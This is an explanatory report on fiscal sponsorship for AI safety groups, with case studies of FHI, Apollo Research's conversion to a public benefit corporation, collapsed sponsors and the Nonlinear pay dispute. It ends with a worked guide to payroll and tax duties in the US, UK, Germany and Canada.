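A sponsor usually has its own rules for spending, hiring, travel and events, which its projects have to follow. When a researcher finds a good candidate, the sponsor may still need to approve the salary, decide whether the person is an employee or a contractor, and issue the contract. A workshop abroad may need approval under the sponsor's travel policy. The project may also have to use the sponsor's expense software, even if it's a poor fit. New teams often benefit from ready-made rules because they have so much else to decide, but an older team with its own habits is more likely to find them a nuisance.

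Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* tells founders they keep their autonomy and decision-making authority. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship in Challenging Times* recommends giving the leaders of every Model A project a written guide explaining that the sponsor's board has ultimate control over the project's activities and communications. These descriptions usually don't conflict, but when they do, the board decides.

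The Future of Humanity Institute, an early center of research on AI risk, shows how a host can stop an organization from hiring and raising money. It was part of Oxford University, where the Faculty of Philosophy administered its money and appointments. Staff once counted 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2018 the institute won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, but much of this went unspent because the Faculty had little capacity for hiring and then stopped it. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the Faculty froze both hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute's AI governance team left in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became GovAI, which later joined another host, Effective Ventures. The Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts,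 and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg also admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and did not adapt its informal structure well as it grew. Because he worked at the institute, these admissions are more credible than his complaints about the Faculty.

University groups can avoid some of this with outside support. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, handles some spending outside the university for academic researchers who work on risks to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy lists a $59,400 grant to the charity for the InterACT Lab, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Such support can speed up a purchase or a contractor's payment, but it cannot create a university post or lift a hiring freeze.

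### Apollo Research leaves to become a company

Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior. It started in London in 2023 as a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities and planned to leave after 6 to 12 months. In Apollo's launch announcement, the founders said they were considering a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation as its future legal form. They worried about profit incentives and said that ideally charitable or public money would fund it entirely.

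On 20 January, after about two and a half years with its sponsor, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving to become a public benefit corporation. It expected more demand for its testing than a nonprofit could serve, and it was building a product to monitor AI coding agents. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y had funded the product. A charity cannot sell shares to investors, so this plan required a company.

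It also created a legal problem, because a charity had held Apollo's money and employed its people. The sponsor could not simply hand everything over, for reasons that follow from the Model A arrangement:

1. Donors had given their money to the sponsor. Apollo Research's donation page told supporters that their gifts would go to Rethink Priorities, which would then assign them to Apollo.
2. A Model A sponsor normally owns what its employees create with that money. At Superbloom, for example, intellectual property belongs to the sponsor unless a written agreement provides otherwise.
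3. US law bars a charity from giving improper private benefits. If a sponsor gave valuable software to a company for nothing, the company's owners would profit from work that donors had paid for and may have deducted from their taxes.
4. The usual exit is open only to charities. As Nonprofit Law Blog explains, a project may move to another qualifying sponsor or to an independent charity, and only with its sponsor's final approval. A PBC is neither, whatever public purpose its charter names.
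5. The company can, however, buy the property at a fair price. The nonprofit then holds cash where it used to hold software, and it must still spend that cash on its charitable purposes.

Whether such a sale is fair depends on the price, and the buyers may be the people who wrote the software. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Its announcement gives neither the price nor a list of what it bought. Research software is hard to value because a set of tests may cost little to rebuild, while a successful product built on them could earn a great deal. Outsiders cannot judge whether the nonprofit got a good price without knowing the valuer's method, but an independent valuation is still much better evidence than a figure agreed between colleagues.

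Apollo had warned its funders since 2023 that it might become a company, so the change should not have surprised them. It had not yet decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but it aimed to spend the remaining money in line with the nonprofit's mission, perhaps on building the field of AI evaluations, the science of scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own), or policy for cases where people lose control of AI. Apollo did not say how much money was left or who would decide how to spend it.

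Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on the company's board for "mission directors", to replace some of the protection that charity law had given its mission. These directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him by simple majority. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards. Company status can also affect which visas foreign researchers can get.

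Luthien, a younger group that works on AI coding agents, also moved from a nonprofit to a company in early 2026, but its move was simpler. It wanted to join a start-up program that accepted only for-profit groups, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide on its tax-deductible status. Its founders had signed their intellectual property over directly to the new company when they formed it, so the nonprofit had none to sell. They handled existing grants by talking to each funder separately. A group that thinks it may become a company can assign intellectual property this way early on, but only for work the founders own, which excludes what they made as a charity's employees.

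A project can leave its host more easily if it remains a charity. Epoch also left Rethink Priorities, and Epoch AI's *Our Funding* describes it as a 501(c)(3), so it did not have to buy its work at a commercial price. Leaving still takes a lot of administration, and Sentient Futures, originally called AI for Animals, spent about nine months separating from Hive, an animal advocacy charity. Hive's *What we learned spinning out a project* estimates that three to five months would often be enough, but the two teams had to divide shared accounts one by one, and supporters kept confusing the two organizations. Hive's leaders found deciding to separate the hardest part, because they were attached to the project. They recommend starting once a project's aims clearly differ from its host's, since every extra month adds shared systems to separate.

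### Two sponsors that ran out of money

Sponsors often hold many projects' money in one bank account and track each project's share in their books. Suppose one project has $100,000, another has $50,000 and a third has nothing. The sponsor lets the third spend $40,000 because a funder has promised to reimburse it. The bank account now holds $110,000, but the first two projects still see balances totaling $150,000. They won't notice the gap if the funder pays, but if it doesn't, the last project to withdraw its money will be $40,000 short.

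The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia, a sponsor with no connection to AI safety, let this go on for years. It sponsored Lil' Filmmakers, which teaches young people to make films. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank*, the first sign of trouble came in March 2025, when the Federation missed a rent payment for the project. It paid later, and the project's founder assumed this was a one-off mistake. On 27 August, she and her staff were not paid, because the Federation's new chief executive had just frozen all outgoing payments to find out how much money there was. In November the Federation announced that it would end its sponsorship program on 31 December.

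The Federation had grown from $774,000 in revenue in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, and its bookkeeping had not kept up. Staff did not always collect receipts. Projects could draw checks on money they did not have, and they received balance statements that were out of date or wrong. The chief executive blamed poor management and denied any embezzlement. An adviser who helped wind down the program agreed that there seemed to be no bad intent. WHYY's *We have to save ourselves* quotes the adviser as saying that the Federation had been "robbing Peter to pay Paul". The chief executive thought the causes were more complicated. Some grants paid out only after a project had spent the money, and an online fundraising platform had failed while holding about $84,000 of the Federation's money.

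A financial review found that 24 active projects had lost $426,081, an average of about $17,750 each. A campaign run by leaders of the affected groups puts the total loss at $719,812 across 62 organizations, or about $11,600 each. Much of the difference may come from which groups each estimate counts, since the Federation's list had included inactive ones. The damage was also more uneven than these averages suggest. Ones Up, which placed teenagers in paid work and had a budget of around $800,000, closed permanently.

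The International Humanities Center in California had failed in a similar way. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported that it sponsored more than 200 groups for a 10% fee, and that about $1 million of their money had disappeared by the time it closed in early 2012. One group, the Afghan Women's Mission, reported losing $404,967. The Center's revenue had grown almost ninefold in four years. Before the collapse, payments that used to take a day were taking two or three weeks, and a project leader heard that only one employee could process them. In December 2011, the Center's director told some of the projects that it could not meet its obligations. He denied that it had diverted any money. There were also unconfirmed reports that it had lost a large sum to a scam, so disorganization may not fully explain the collapse.

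The Center's public tax returns had shown signs of trouble. At the end of 2009 it recorded about $1.55 million in restricted funds, mostly for its projects, but had only about $456,000 in cash and savings. Some of the difference may have been grants it had not yet received. Its unrestricted funds had also been negative since the start of 2008, which suggests that it was spending projects' money on itself. Few small groups would have known to check the returns, and some had chosen a sponsor because they could not read accounts.

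The same check on Ashgro is reassuring. Its return for 2024, reproduced by the charity-data site Siviq, shows $3.19 million in cash and savings, enough to cover the $2.91 million that donors had restricted. Auditors had examined the accounts. A year earlier, Ashgro had first reported all $1.64 million of its net assets as unrestricted, and the audit reclassified $1.52 million of that as restricted. Ashgro called the change immaterial in its filing because the total stayed the same, but it matters a good deal to a project, since unrestricted money is not reserved for it. Ashgro's revenue had doubled in a year, and fast growth preceded both collapses, so its projects should repeat the check every year.

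No AI safety project has publicly reported losing money because its sponsor spent that money on another project. The closest case is Effective Ventures, where overspending came out of a common reserve. Sponsors rarely collapse, and few host AI safety work, so the lack of a reported loss does not show that the field's sponsors are unusually safe.

### What to put in the agreement

A sponsor that promises to keep a project's money in a "restricted fund" may only record it as a line in its books. The agreement should forbid the sponsor from lending one project's money to another or letting any project's balance fall below zero. It should also require enough cash to cover all restricted balances, monthly statements that match the bank account, and a yearly independent audit that projects can read. Projects should also ask who makes the payments. Code for Science & Society's *Fiscal Sponsorship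 Fees* lists a chief financial officer, a director of finance and an accounts payable manager, whereas the International Humanities Center depended on one person who went on vacation. These terms do not protect a project from every claim against its sponsor, so a group with a large grant could also ask its funder to pay in installments so that the sponsor holds less of its money at a time.

The agreement's exit terms should specify who can decide to leave, how quickly the sponsor must respond, and what moves with the project, including unspent grants, contracts and staff. They cannot remove the sponsor's final approval or let charitable money follow the team into a company, but they can limit the grounds for refusal and set a deadline for the transfer. Similar limits help with everyday vetoes. A sponsor might agree to decide on contracts within five working days, and to let the project's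 leader hire within an approved budget unless there is a legal objection.

It is easiest to settle who owns intellectual property before anyone has written anything valuable. The agreement should list what the founders bring and specify who will own what they make under the sponsor. If the sponsor will own it, an open-source license lets the team keep using published code after it leaves, on the same terms as everyone else. A group that might become a company can agree in advance on the right to buy the rest at an independently assessed price, and on who will choose the valuer and who will pay for the valuation.

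Projects need notice most when their host is the one leaving. Rethink Charity, which had once sponsored Rethink Priorities, ended its sponsorship program in 2022 because it thought other sponsors could now do the job as well for a similar price. Its projects that year had included AI Safety Support and Nonlinear, and it said it was helping those that remained plan their next steps. The Philadelphia sponsor formally announced its program's closure less than two months in advance, and by then staff had already gone unpaid. A sponsor can reasonably promise 90 days' notice of closure and help with moving to a new host. It should also promise to tell every project immediately if it may miss a payroll, because the money may already be gone by the time formal notice is due.

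## Nonlinear: a dispute over pay that was not settled in writing

A new group also needs written terms with the people who work for it, and people who like each other tend to put these off. Nonlinear, a small organization that helps people start AI safety projects, put them off in its early days. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded it in 2021, and Spartz funded most of it himself. They moved between rented houses in several countries. Two people, whom the published accounts call Alice and Chloe, joined them around the start of 2022 and had left by that July. More than a year later, the two sides were still arguing in public about what they had agreed.

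The evidence about pay and status, which were only part of the dispute, comes from four accounts. Pace (2023) investigated for 100 to 200 hours and set out the workers' complaints in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. He warned readers that he had mostly searched for negative information, and he promised Alice and Chloe $5,000 each for coming forward. Chloe added her own statement. Nonlinear replied in December 2023 with a long rebuttal, mostly by Woods, and an appendix of more than 200 pages. Brennan, a writer who read all of it, found at least three factual errors in Pace's post and found that Nonlinear's reply repeatedly misrepresented its opponents. Brennan still thought the two sides agreed on the general outline, and the points they agree on are the safest evidence here.

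### The offer

Each worker was to get $1,000 a month in cash, and the founders would cover rent, food and travel. Nonlinear estimated the package at about $70,000 a year, including about $58,000 in living and travel costs. Readers who looked up archived copies of Chloe's job advertisement found that it gave no figure and promised an amount depending on "role fit and employee needs".

In a recorded interview, Woods described a package roughly equivalent to $70,000 a year. She listed housing, food and travel, then mentioned $1,000 a month on top. Some readers of the transcript counted the stipend as part of the $70,000, while others added it and got $82,000. Nonlinear says it never planned to make the costs add up to a set sum, because the idea was that Chloe would live as the founders did.

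The evidence on the basic pay terms favors Nonlinear. Brennan concluded that both workers had agreed to a stipend plus expenses and were not surprised by it. Pace himself wrote that Nonlinear had mostly not withheld promised salary.

### A contract sent after work began

Nonlinear says it put Chloe's terms in writing and has a work contract and interview recordings to prove it. It also complains that Pace refused to look at this evidence before he published. In the online discussion that followed, readers noticed from Nonlinear's documents that it had sent Chloe the contract six days after she started. One reader could find only a screenshot of a Google document, and several asked whether or when she had signed the contract.

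A law student among them thought the signature hardly mattered, because a contract can bind someone who keeps working under it, and this one matched what Woods had told Chloe beforehand. Others replied that Chloe had already started the job, possibly after flying abroad for it, and that she had not accepted the terms by taking the money, because she had not been drawing the stipend. The student conceded that an explicit refusal to sign would have weakened Nonlinear's case, but nobody in the exchange knew whether Chloe had refused.

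The interview recording is better evidence than the contract because it shows what Chloe heard before she took the job. The contract arrived in her first week and she may never have signed it, so it mainly shows what Nonlinear thought the terms were.

### Late payments and an unpaid payroll manager

Brennan points out that Nonlinear's own screenshots show Alice's April stipend reaching her account in mid-June and her May stipend in July, although Nonlinear says it consistently paid her on time. Nonlinear had sent the April stipend on time, but a verification step seems to have delayed it. Woods said the May stipend was late because Alice had wanted space.

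The two sides also disagree about whether Alice's stipend began in February or April. Pace could not settle this, because there was no formal record and many transfers between them had no clear label. He writes that Alice received about €2,900 in overdue salary when she left. The founders told him they had paid about $2,900 in outstanding reimbursements around the same time. This was probably the same payment, in which case the two sides disagreed about whether it was wages.

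Chloe ran payroll, and by Woods's account she chose not to pay herself. She received one payment of $5,500 at the end, which matches about five and a half months of the stipend. Some readers took this as a sign that she had never accepted the terms, while the law student thought she had no grounds to dispute them. If a second person had approved the payroll each month, they would have seen by the end of January that an employee had received nothing.

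### What counted as pay

Chloe says her complaint was about the founders being "verbally unclear about what the compensation entailed", not about the amount or even the legality of her pay. She gives the example of a laptop that Spartz bought her in January as a productivity tool. She had not asked for it or been told it would count as pay, but he later said it had raised her January salary.

Medical costs caused similar confusion. Pace reports that Alice and Chloe spent several days driving around Puerto Rico looking for cheaper treatment for one of them because they did not know whether the founders would pay. Brennan found no agreement to cover such costs, and Woods described Spartz's payments for Alice as help from his own pocket. Yet Nonlinear includes medical costs when it values Alice's package at about $73,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with Woods's description.

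Nonlinear later added up what it had spent on each worker. Brennan found that the spending was on course for roughly $70,000 to $75,000 a year each, which supports the original estimate. But the columns did not add up, and Alice's individual expenses, subtotals and stated total gave three different sums. Her figures also included rent for rooms while she was staying elsewhere. About a quarter of the spending on Chloe went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone, which she needed for the job. On a $70,000 package, that would be about $17,500, which most employers would treat as a business expense rather than pay, although Nonlinear did let her keep the laptop.

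A leisure trip could count as pay and also involve work. Nonlinear counted trips to the island of St. Barths among the benefits it paid for. Chloe says that for one trip she spent part of a day off checking seven people's travel documents, booking ferries and looking for vehicles to rent on the island. Nonlinear describes the same trip as a free holiday that required one hour of work.

Nonlinear defends the package by comparing it to a subsidized hostel for people in effective altruism, where nobody would describe a resident's small allowance as their whole income. It says that Chloe beat 75 other applicants and that many people would have loved the job. That is a fair point about people who want to travel. But a professional nanny who commented on Nonlinear's reply explained that experienced household staff charge their full rate on trips, often with a daily allowance on top, and do not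 accept travel as payment. She thought well-meaning employers often didn't realize this. Unlike a plane ticket, cash can be saved or used to rent a room away from the boss.

Nonlinear also points out that when Alice asked for cash instead, it agreed and let her set her own pay, at a rate of $72,000 a year. Chloe raised the idea only when she resigned. In a comment that Pace reproduces, she says she suggested a $75,000 salary in place of the package, but Woods thought she wanted it in addition to free room and board.

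### Employee, founder or travelling companion

Alice began traveling with the founders in November 2021, while she still had another job. She gradually took on work for Nonlinear, and it was never clear to everyone when she had joined. According to Pace, Woods had regarded her as an employee since the end of February. Spartz saw her mainly as a companion who chose to collaborate with them, and the $1,000 a month as a generous gift. In Pace's summary of a three-hour call, the founders said they had hired one person and "kind-of-technically-hired" another. Spartz called it a good summary, but Nonlinear objects that Pace left out the rest of Spartz's message, which said some points still needed clarification.

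The ownership of Alice's project was equally unclear. She believed she was starting her own organization with Nonlinear's support. Nonlinear says she managed one of its projects, with a budget of about $240,000, that it has this in writing in several places, and that it never sent her a grant agreement. Pace reports that she quit after learning that the money for her project would stay in Nonlinear's bank account.

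That fact does not settle who was right, because it is true of any sponsored project. The head of a magazine hosted by Effective Ventures told Brennan that she had full control of her project, though she too reported to her sponsor's chief executive and kept her funds in the sponsor's account. Brennan thought Nonlinear had given Alice good reason to believe the organization was hers, including talk of possible independence within six months, but did not conclude that it was. Woods admits that she went three weeks without properly discussing work with Alice and let the misunderstanding continue.

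They also disagreed about how the work ended. Nonlinear says Alice asked for payment for weeks she had worked after quitting, and that she would not share credit for a project that six colleagues had helped build. Alice has apparently not given her account in public.

### Waiting for an employer and a visa

Pace says that Nonlinear never legally employed either worker and that their money came from Spartz's personal funds. Brennan quotes Woods's reply that Nonlinear had not yet incorporated and had hired Chloe partly to arrange this. Chloe, the founders' first recruit, had not finished after five months.

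Brennan, who is not a lawyer, doubted that they needed to wait. Nonlinear's job advertisement described the organization as a project of Spartz Philanthropies, an existing nonprofit. The IRS had revoked that nonprofit's tax exemption in 2021 for three years of missing returns, which Nonlinear blamed on an IRS error. But an organization can employ people without being tax-exempt. Nonlinear also had a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Charity, which might have been able to put Chloe on its payroll, depending on the sponsorship model they had agreed on.

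Pace gave Brennan another explanation. He said Chloe's pay was to start once she had an H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreign staff, and that the founders expected her to prepare both her own part of the application and the employer's. Brennan heard this shortly before publishing and had no time to check it with Nonlinear. The explanation also fits poorly with the stipend, which Nonlinear says Chloe could have drawn all along. If it is true, the two delays made each other worse, because an employer has to file the petition and Nonlinear did not yet legally exist.

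### What one signed page would have fixed

One commenter lost many thousands of dollars after relying on a perfectly clear verbal agreement with a well-known organization. They were too afraid of reprisals to complain openly, so reputation gave them little protection. Another commenter, who had worked without contracts for people they knew, had argued that fear of a bad reputation keeps both sides honest, but later agreed that a written note is almost always better than none. A freelancer described an easy way to get terms in writing, by emailing them to the client after a conversation and not starting work until the client confirms them.

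A page signed before the first day could have covered most of the points in dispute:

| Term | What was unclear at Nonlinear | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Role | How much household work came with Chloe's operations job | Main duties, hours and days off |
| Status | Whether Alice was an employee, a founder or a companion | The status, the start date and the legal employer |
| Pay | Whether $70,000 was a promise or an estimate | The cash amount, the payday and who approves payroll |
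| Expenses | Whether laptops and medical bills counted as pay | What the group covers, up to what limit, and that work equipment is not pay |
| Place of work | Whether staff could live apart from the founders | The countries, who chooses the housing, and a cash allowance for anyone who lives elsewhere |
| Notice | Which work after resignation earned pay | The notice period, the last paid day and a deadline for the final payment |
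| Intellectual property | Who owned Alice's project and controlled its money | Who keeps the work, the name and the funds if she leaves |

Putting the terms in writing could not have given Chloe a legal employer or a visa, or made the arrangement lawful if it broke tax or minimum-wage rules, as Brennan suspected. Someone would still have had to run payroll every month. The founders would also still have been her housemates and mentors and paid for her food, which makes it hard for anyone to insist on a written term.

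Alice's case also shows a limit of signing terms on the first day, since people disagree about when her first day was. A group that lets visitors gradually become workers needs to write down the terms earlier, for example before it assigns someone regular work or first pays them.

Nonlinear rejects most of the accusations but says it has ended its live-in arrangement with employees and changed its pay structure. All its staff now work remotely. Woods has said Nonlinear pays an assistant $50 an hour, which makes it much harder to dispute what counts as pay.

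## Payroll and tax rules applied to a four-person team

The payroll and tax rules that apply to an organization and its worker depend mostly on where the worker lives, so a remote research team can fall under several countries' rules at once.

Suppose a new US charity employs a director in California for $120,000 a year, a researcher in London for £70,000 and a researcher in Berlin for €75,000. A fourth person, in Toronto, invoices the charity C$100,000 a year as a contractor but works full time on tasks the director sets. The charity has 501(c)(3) status and no office abroad, both researchers work from home, and all four people can legally work where they live. A fiscal sponsor that took over payroll would face the same rules. The coordinator of AISafety.info, an information site, credits Ashgro with helping it work out how to pay a global team.

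### The director in California

The charity registers with the IRS and with California's Employment Development Department (EDD), and withholds federal and state income tax each payday. The IRS's *Publication 15* lists the 2026 Social Security tax as 6.2% each for employer and employee, on wages up to $184,500, and Medicare tax as 1.45% each on all wages. For these two taxes, the charity withholds $9,180 from the director's pay and pays another $9,180 itself. It also withholds 1.3%, or $1,560, for state disability insurance.

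California charges a new employer 3.4% for unemployment insurance and 0.1% for a training fund, both on the first $7,000 of pay, which adds $245. A company would also owe 2.1% of that $7,000 in federal unemployment tax, according to EDD's *2026 Federal and State Payroll Taxes*. Nolo's *Should Nonprofits Pay State Unemployment Tax or Self-Insure?* explains that 501(c)(3) charities do not pay this federal tax, so the charity's total on top of salary is $9,425.

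A California charity can also choose to reimburse EDD for the unemployment benefits its former staff draw instead of paying the state unemployment tax. That is a poor choice for a group with one grant. Benefits can reach $450 a week, according to EDD's *2026 Payroll Tax Rates, Taxable Wage Limits, and Maximum Benefit Amounts*, and 26 weeks at that rate would cost $11,700, or about 49 years of the $238 tax.

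### The researcher in London

British employers deduct income tax and National Insurance, the social security contribution, through a system called PAYE. A foreign employer has to run PAYE only if it has a tax presence in Britain, and the tax authority's staff guidance, HMRC's *PAYE Manual*, does not treat an employee's home as one. Whether the employer owes its own share of National Insurance depends on a similar test in HMRC's *National Insurance Manual*. The charity can therefore employ someone in London without owing HMRC anything.

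The researcher still owes tax. Under the direct payment scheme in HMRC's *PAYE Manual*, employees of a foreign employer with no British address pay their own income tax and National Insurance. On a £70,000 salary, that is £15,432 in income tax and £3,411 in National Insurance at the rates in HMRC's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*. On its forum, HMRC (2024) offered a worker in this position a second option, a scheme for National Insurance alone plus an annual tax return. Either way, the researcher has to run a payroll for one person. The charity can spare them this work by operating PAYE voluntarily, which HMRC's *Globally mobile employees and PAYE* (2025) allows.

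Small decisions can end the exemption, because HMRC counts a British bank account, a rental agreement for premises and payment of an employee's rent or mortgage as evidence of a place of business. A charity with a place of business owes 15% of pay above £5,000, which comes to £9,750 here. An allowance of up to £10,500 a year would probably cover the whole bill, but only if the charity registered and claimed it. The charity may also have to contribute at least about £1,320 a year to a workplace pension.

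### The researcher in Berlin

Income tax works much the same way in Germany as in London. Section 38 of the German income tax act, reproduced in Haufe's *Einkommensteuergesetz § 38 Erhebung der Lohnsteuer*, requires an employer to withhold wage tax if it has a seat, a permanent establishment or a permanent representative in Germany. This charity has none of these, so the researcher pays the tax directly.

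Social insurance is different, because it follows the place of work. As Fasel (2024), in *Ausland und Entsendung*, explains, German rules apply to someone who works from home in Germany for a company abroad. TK's *Social insurance*, a guide from a large German health insurer, sets out what a foreign employer has to do:

1. Apply to the Federal Employment Agency for a company number.
2. Ask the researcher which health insurance fund they have chosen, since the fund collects all the contributions.
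3. Register the researcher online. The free-standing reporting portal requires a German tax number, which foreign companies get by post from the tax office in Neubrandenburg.
4. Send the fund a statement by the fifth-last banking day of each month and pay by the third-last.
5. Appoint a representative in Germany to keep the payroll records in German. The researcher can do this.
6. Report the year's pay by 15 February.

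According to the guide, a foreign employer can also arrange for the employee to handle the payments. That option is based on an EU regulation, so a US charity should not count on it, and the employer stays liable in any case.

*Rechengrößen in der Sozialversicherung 2026* (2025), a rate sheet from the employers' association Arbeitgeberverband Lüneburg, lists contribution rates of 18.6% for pensions and 2.6% for unemployment insurance, on pay up to €101,400. Health insurance costs 14.6% plus an average supplement of 2.9%, and long-term care insurance costs 3.6%, both on pay up to €69,750. Employer and employee split these contributions equally, and the employer alone pays 0.15% toward an insolvency fund. The charity owes €15,421, about a fifth of the salary, not counting some smaller levies for sick pay, maternity and accidents. It withholds €15,727 from the researcher, who has no children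 and so pays slightly more for care insurance.

### The contractor in Toronto

Nobody withholds anything from the pay of the Toronto worker, whose contract says "contractor". Canadian courts and tax officials decide whether a worker is an employee by looking at who controls how the work is done, who provides the equipment, whether the worker can send a substitute or take other clients, and whether they can make a profit or a loss. The parties' stated intention counts only if the facts fit it. A full-time researcher who takes instructions from one client is probably an employee, while someone who sets their own hours, has other clients and charges a fixed price for a finished report probably is not.

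The IRS looks at similar facts, and the test in Germany is whether a person follows instructions and is part of the employer's organization. California is stricter. It presumes employment unless the worker is free of the hirer's control, does work outside the hirer's usual business and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A researcher at a research organization would usually fail the second condition. In Canada and Germany, either side can request an official ruling on the worker's status, which is much cheaper than finding out from an audit.

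In 2025, Congress raised the threshold for reporting a contractor's fees in the US from $600 to $2,000 a year, starting with payments made in 2026. Filing the form does not make a worker a contractor, and the requirement generally does not apply to a Canadian who does all the work in Canada.

If the Canadian tax agency reclassified the worker after a year, the charity could owe about C$12,000 in pension and employment insurance contributions, covering both the employer's and the worker's halves. It should have paid the employer's half, about C$6,200, anyway. The agency also charges a 10% penalty on whatever the employer failed to withhold, which would be about C$2,600 assuming the worker's income tax is C$20,000. The worker could also claim vacation pay, which is at least 4% of wages in Ontario, or C$4,000. These figures assume that Canadian contributions apply in full to an employer with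 no Canadian office, which a Canadian accountant should confirm.

A charity that unintentionally misclassified a US employee as a contractor and paid them $100,000 would owe about $10,700 in federal tax if it had reported the payments, and about $13,700 if it had not. California can add a penalty of $5,000 or more if the misclassification is deliberate.

The table shows the contributions for all four people, with the Toronto worker as an employee. The conversions assume that £1 is worth $1.33, €1 is worth $1.15 and C$1 is worth $0.72.

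| Person | Who pays the income tax over | Charity's contributions | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director, California | Charity | $9,425 | $9,400 |
| Researcher, London | Researcher | £1,321 (pension only) | $1,800 |
| Researcher, Berlin | Researcher | €15,421 | $17,700 |
| Researcher, Toronto | Charity | C$6,219 | $4,500 |

### What an employer of record changes

An employer of record would hire the three people abroad through its own local companies, run their payroll and bill the charity for salaries, contributions and a fee. Fees vary, and the estimates here use $600 a month per person. The charity would still direct the research.

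In Toronto this solves the classification problem, because the worker becomes an ordinary employee. In Berlin it removes the monthly filings, but contributions are still due. The researcher would no longer have to pay income tax separately, since section 38 requires even foreign companies that commercially hire out workers in Germany to withhold it. However, German law usually treats the arrangement as labor leasing, which requires a license and is normally limited to 18 months per placement with one client.

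A founder could easily waste money by using an employer of record for the London researcher. The employer of record has a place of business in Britain, so it owes the £9,750 in National Insurance that the charity avoids, and its other staff will normally have used up the allowance. Including the fee, the charity would pay about $20,000 a year to spare the researcher a job that an accountant might do for $1,500.

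### When the director owes the tax personally

Tax withheld from the director's pay stays in the charity's bank account until the charity sends it to the IRS. If a grant arrives late, the charity may be tempted to spend that money on rent or cloud computing, because a landlord will follow up on a missed payment sooner than the IRS will.

US law discourages this by making individuals liable. According to the IRS's *Employment taxes and the Trust Fund Recovery Penalty (TFRP)*, the agency can collect the unpaid amount from anyone who was responsible for paying it and willfully failed to. Responsible people can include officers, employees and members of a nonprofit's board. Someone is responsible if they used independent judgment over the organization's finances, so an assistant who only pays the bills a manager has picked out is not. A failure to pay can be willful even without a bad motive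 if the person should have known about the debt and was plainly indifferent to it. Paying other creditors first is a sign of willfulness. Unpaid, honorary board members who stay out of daily finances and do not know about the debt are generally protected.

If the charity misses six months of payroll tax payments, the penalty is about $13,400. That equals six months of withheld income tax, assumed here to be $17,600 a year, plus the director's half of Social Security and Medicare taxes for the same period. The penalty excludes the employer's half. The IRS can take the money from the director's own savings after allowing 60 days for an appeal.

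Hiring a payroll company makes a missed payment less likely, but the charity still has to make sure the money arrives. A treasurer can check the charity's payroll returns in its online IRS account every quarter, and should also check the payment record.

### Housing, travel and stipends

Founders sometimes offer a room or a trip in place of salary, but these are usually still taxable. In the United States, housing is tax-free only if the employee has to live on the employer's premises for the employer's convenience. Business travel is tax-free if the employee documents its purpose and cost and returns any excess payment, but a holiday with colleagues doesn't qualify. A worker with no fixed home may not count as traveling. The 2025 law that raised the reporting threshold for contractor payments also made employer reimbursements for moving costs permanently taxable for almost everyone.

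This matters most when cash is a small part of the package. Suppose an unmarried US employee gets $12,000 in cash and $58,000 in housing, food and leisure travel, the split Nonlinear intended. If all of it counts as wages, federal income tax and the employee's contributions come to about $11,900, leaving less than $100 of the cash. The employer owes another $5,400. In Germany the tax and contributions can be much lower, because officials set standard values for pay in kind. ZDH's *Änderungen in der Sozialversicherung zum Jahreswechsel 2025/2026* (2025), from the German skilled-trades federation, lists €285 a month for a room and €345 for full meals.

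Stipends cause similar confusion. A grant to an independent researcher, who chooses the work and owes the charity only a report, is not wages, though the researcher will usually owe income tax on it. A monthly "stipend" for full-time work under a manager is a salary, so calling the Toronto worker's fee a stipend would change nothing. The charity may have to withhold tax from grants to foreign fellows who come to the United States, and the personal liability rule covers the withheld tax too, according to the IRS's *Trust fund recovery penalty*.

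### Records for payments abroad

Manifund, the platform through which Timaeus raised its first grant, faced these questions when it was new. It grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, and an employee's undated working notes on a Manifold page include warnings copied from legal guidance. A US charity that sends money to individuals abroad without proof of charitable use puts its tax status at risk. In one case the IRS refused charitable status to an organization that had kept no record of why the students it supported were eligible.

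Manifund's staff already asked whether each grant served the public before they approved it, but nobody wrote down the answer. An employee realized this was not enough and suggested that whoever approved a project leave a comment explaining why it passed. Grantees abroad would also have to track their spending.

According to the notes, Manifund kept its funds in "one big pot" and tracked each project's share in a database table. It was considering becoming the fiscal sponsor of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety work. The employee, who was 21, was wary of controlling millions of dollars alongside a colleague who liked to move fast and had asked, "can't you feel the timeline burning away". The employee thought a new nonprofit could accept the risk of falling a little short of legal requirements in its own operations, but that a sponsor should meet a higher standard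 because handling legal work is the service it offers. The employee was right about sponsors but too lenient about new nonprofits, since payroll law makes no exception for them.

The charity's file on the Berlin researcher is mostly a contract and payroll records, but a grant to an outside group in Berlin requires more. The charity should record the grant's purpose and why it chose the group, check sanctions lists, limit the use of the money in a written agreement, and collect a report on the spending. It should stop paying if the group misuses the money. It must also make its own decision about each recipient, even when a donor prefers a particular one.

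### Annual returns

A charity of this size files Form 990 with the IRS every year. If it uses the calendar year, the form is due by 15 May, with a six-month extension on request. Because it spends more than $10,000 on work abroad, it has to describe that work in a separate schedule. California requires its own return and a yearly renewal with the attorney general's register of charities. The charity also files quarterly payroll returns with the IRS and the EDD.

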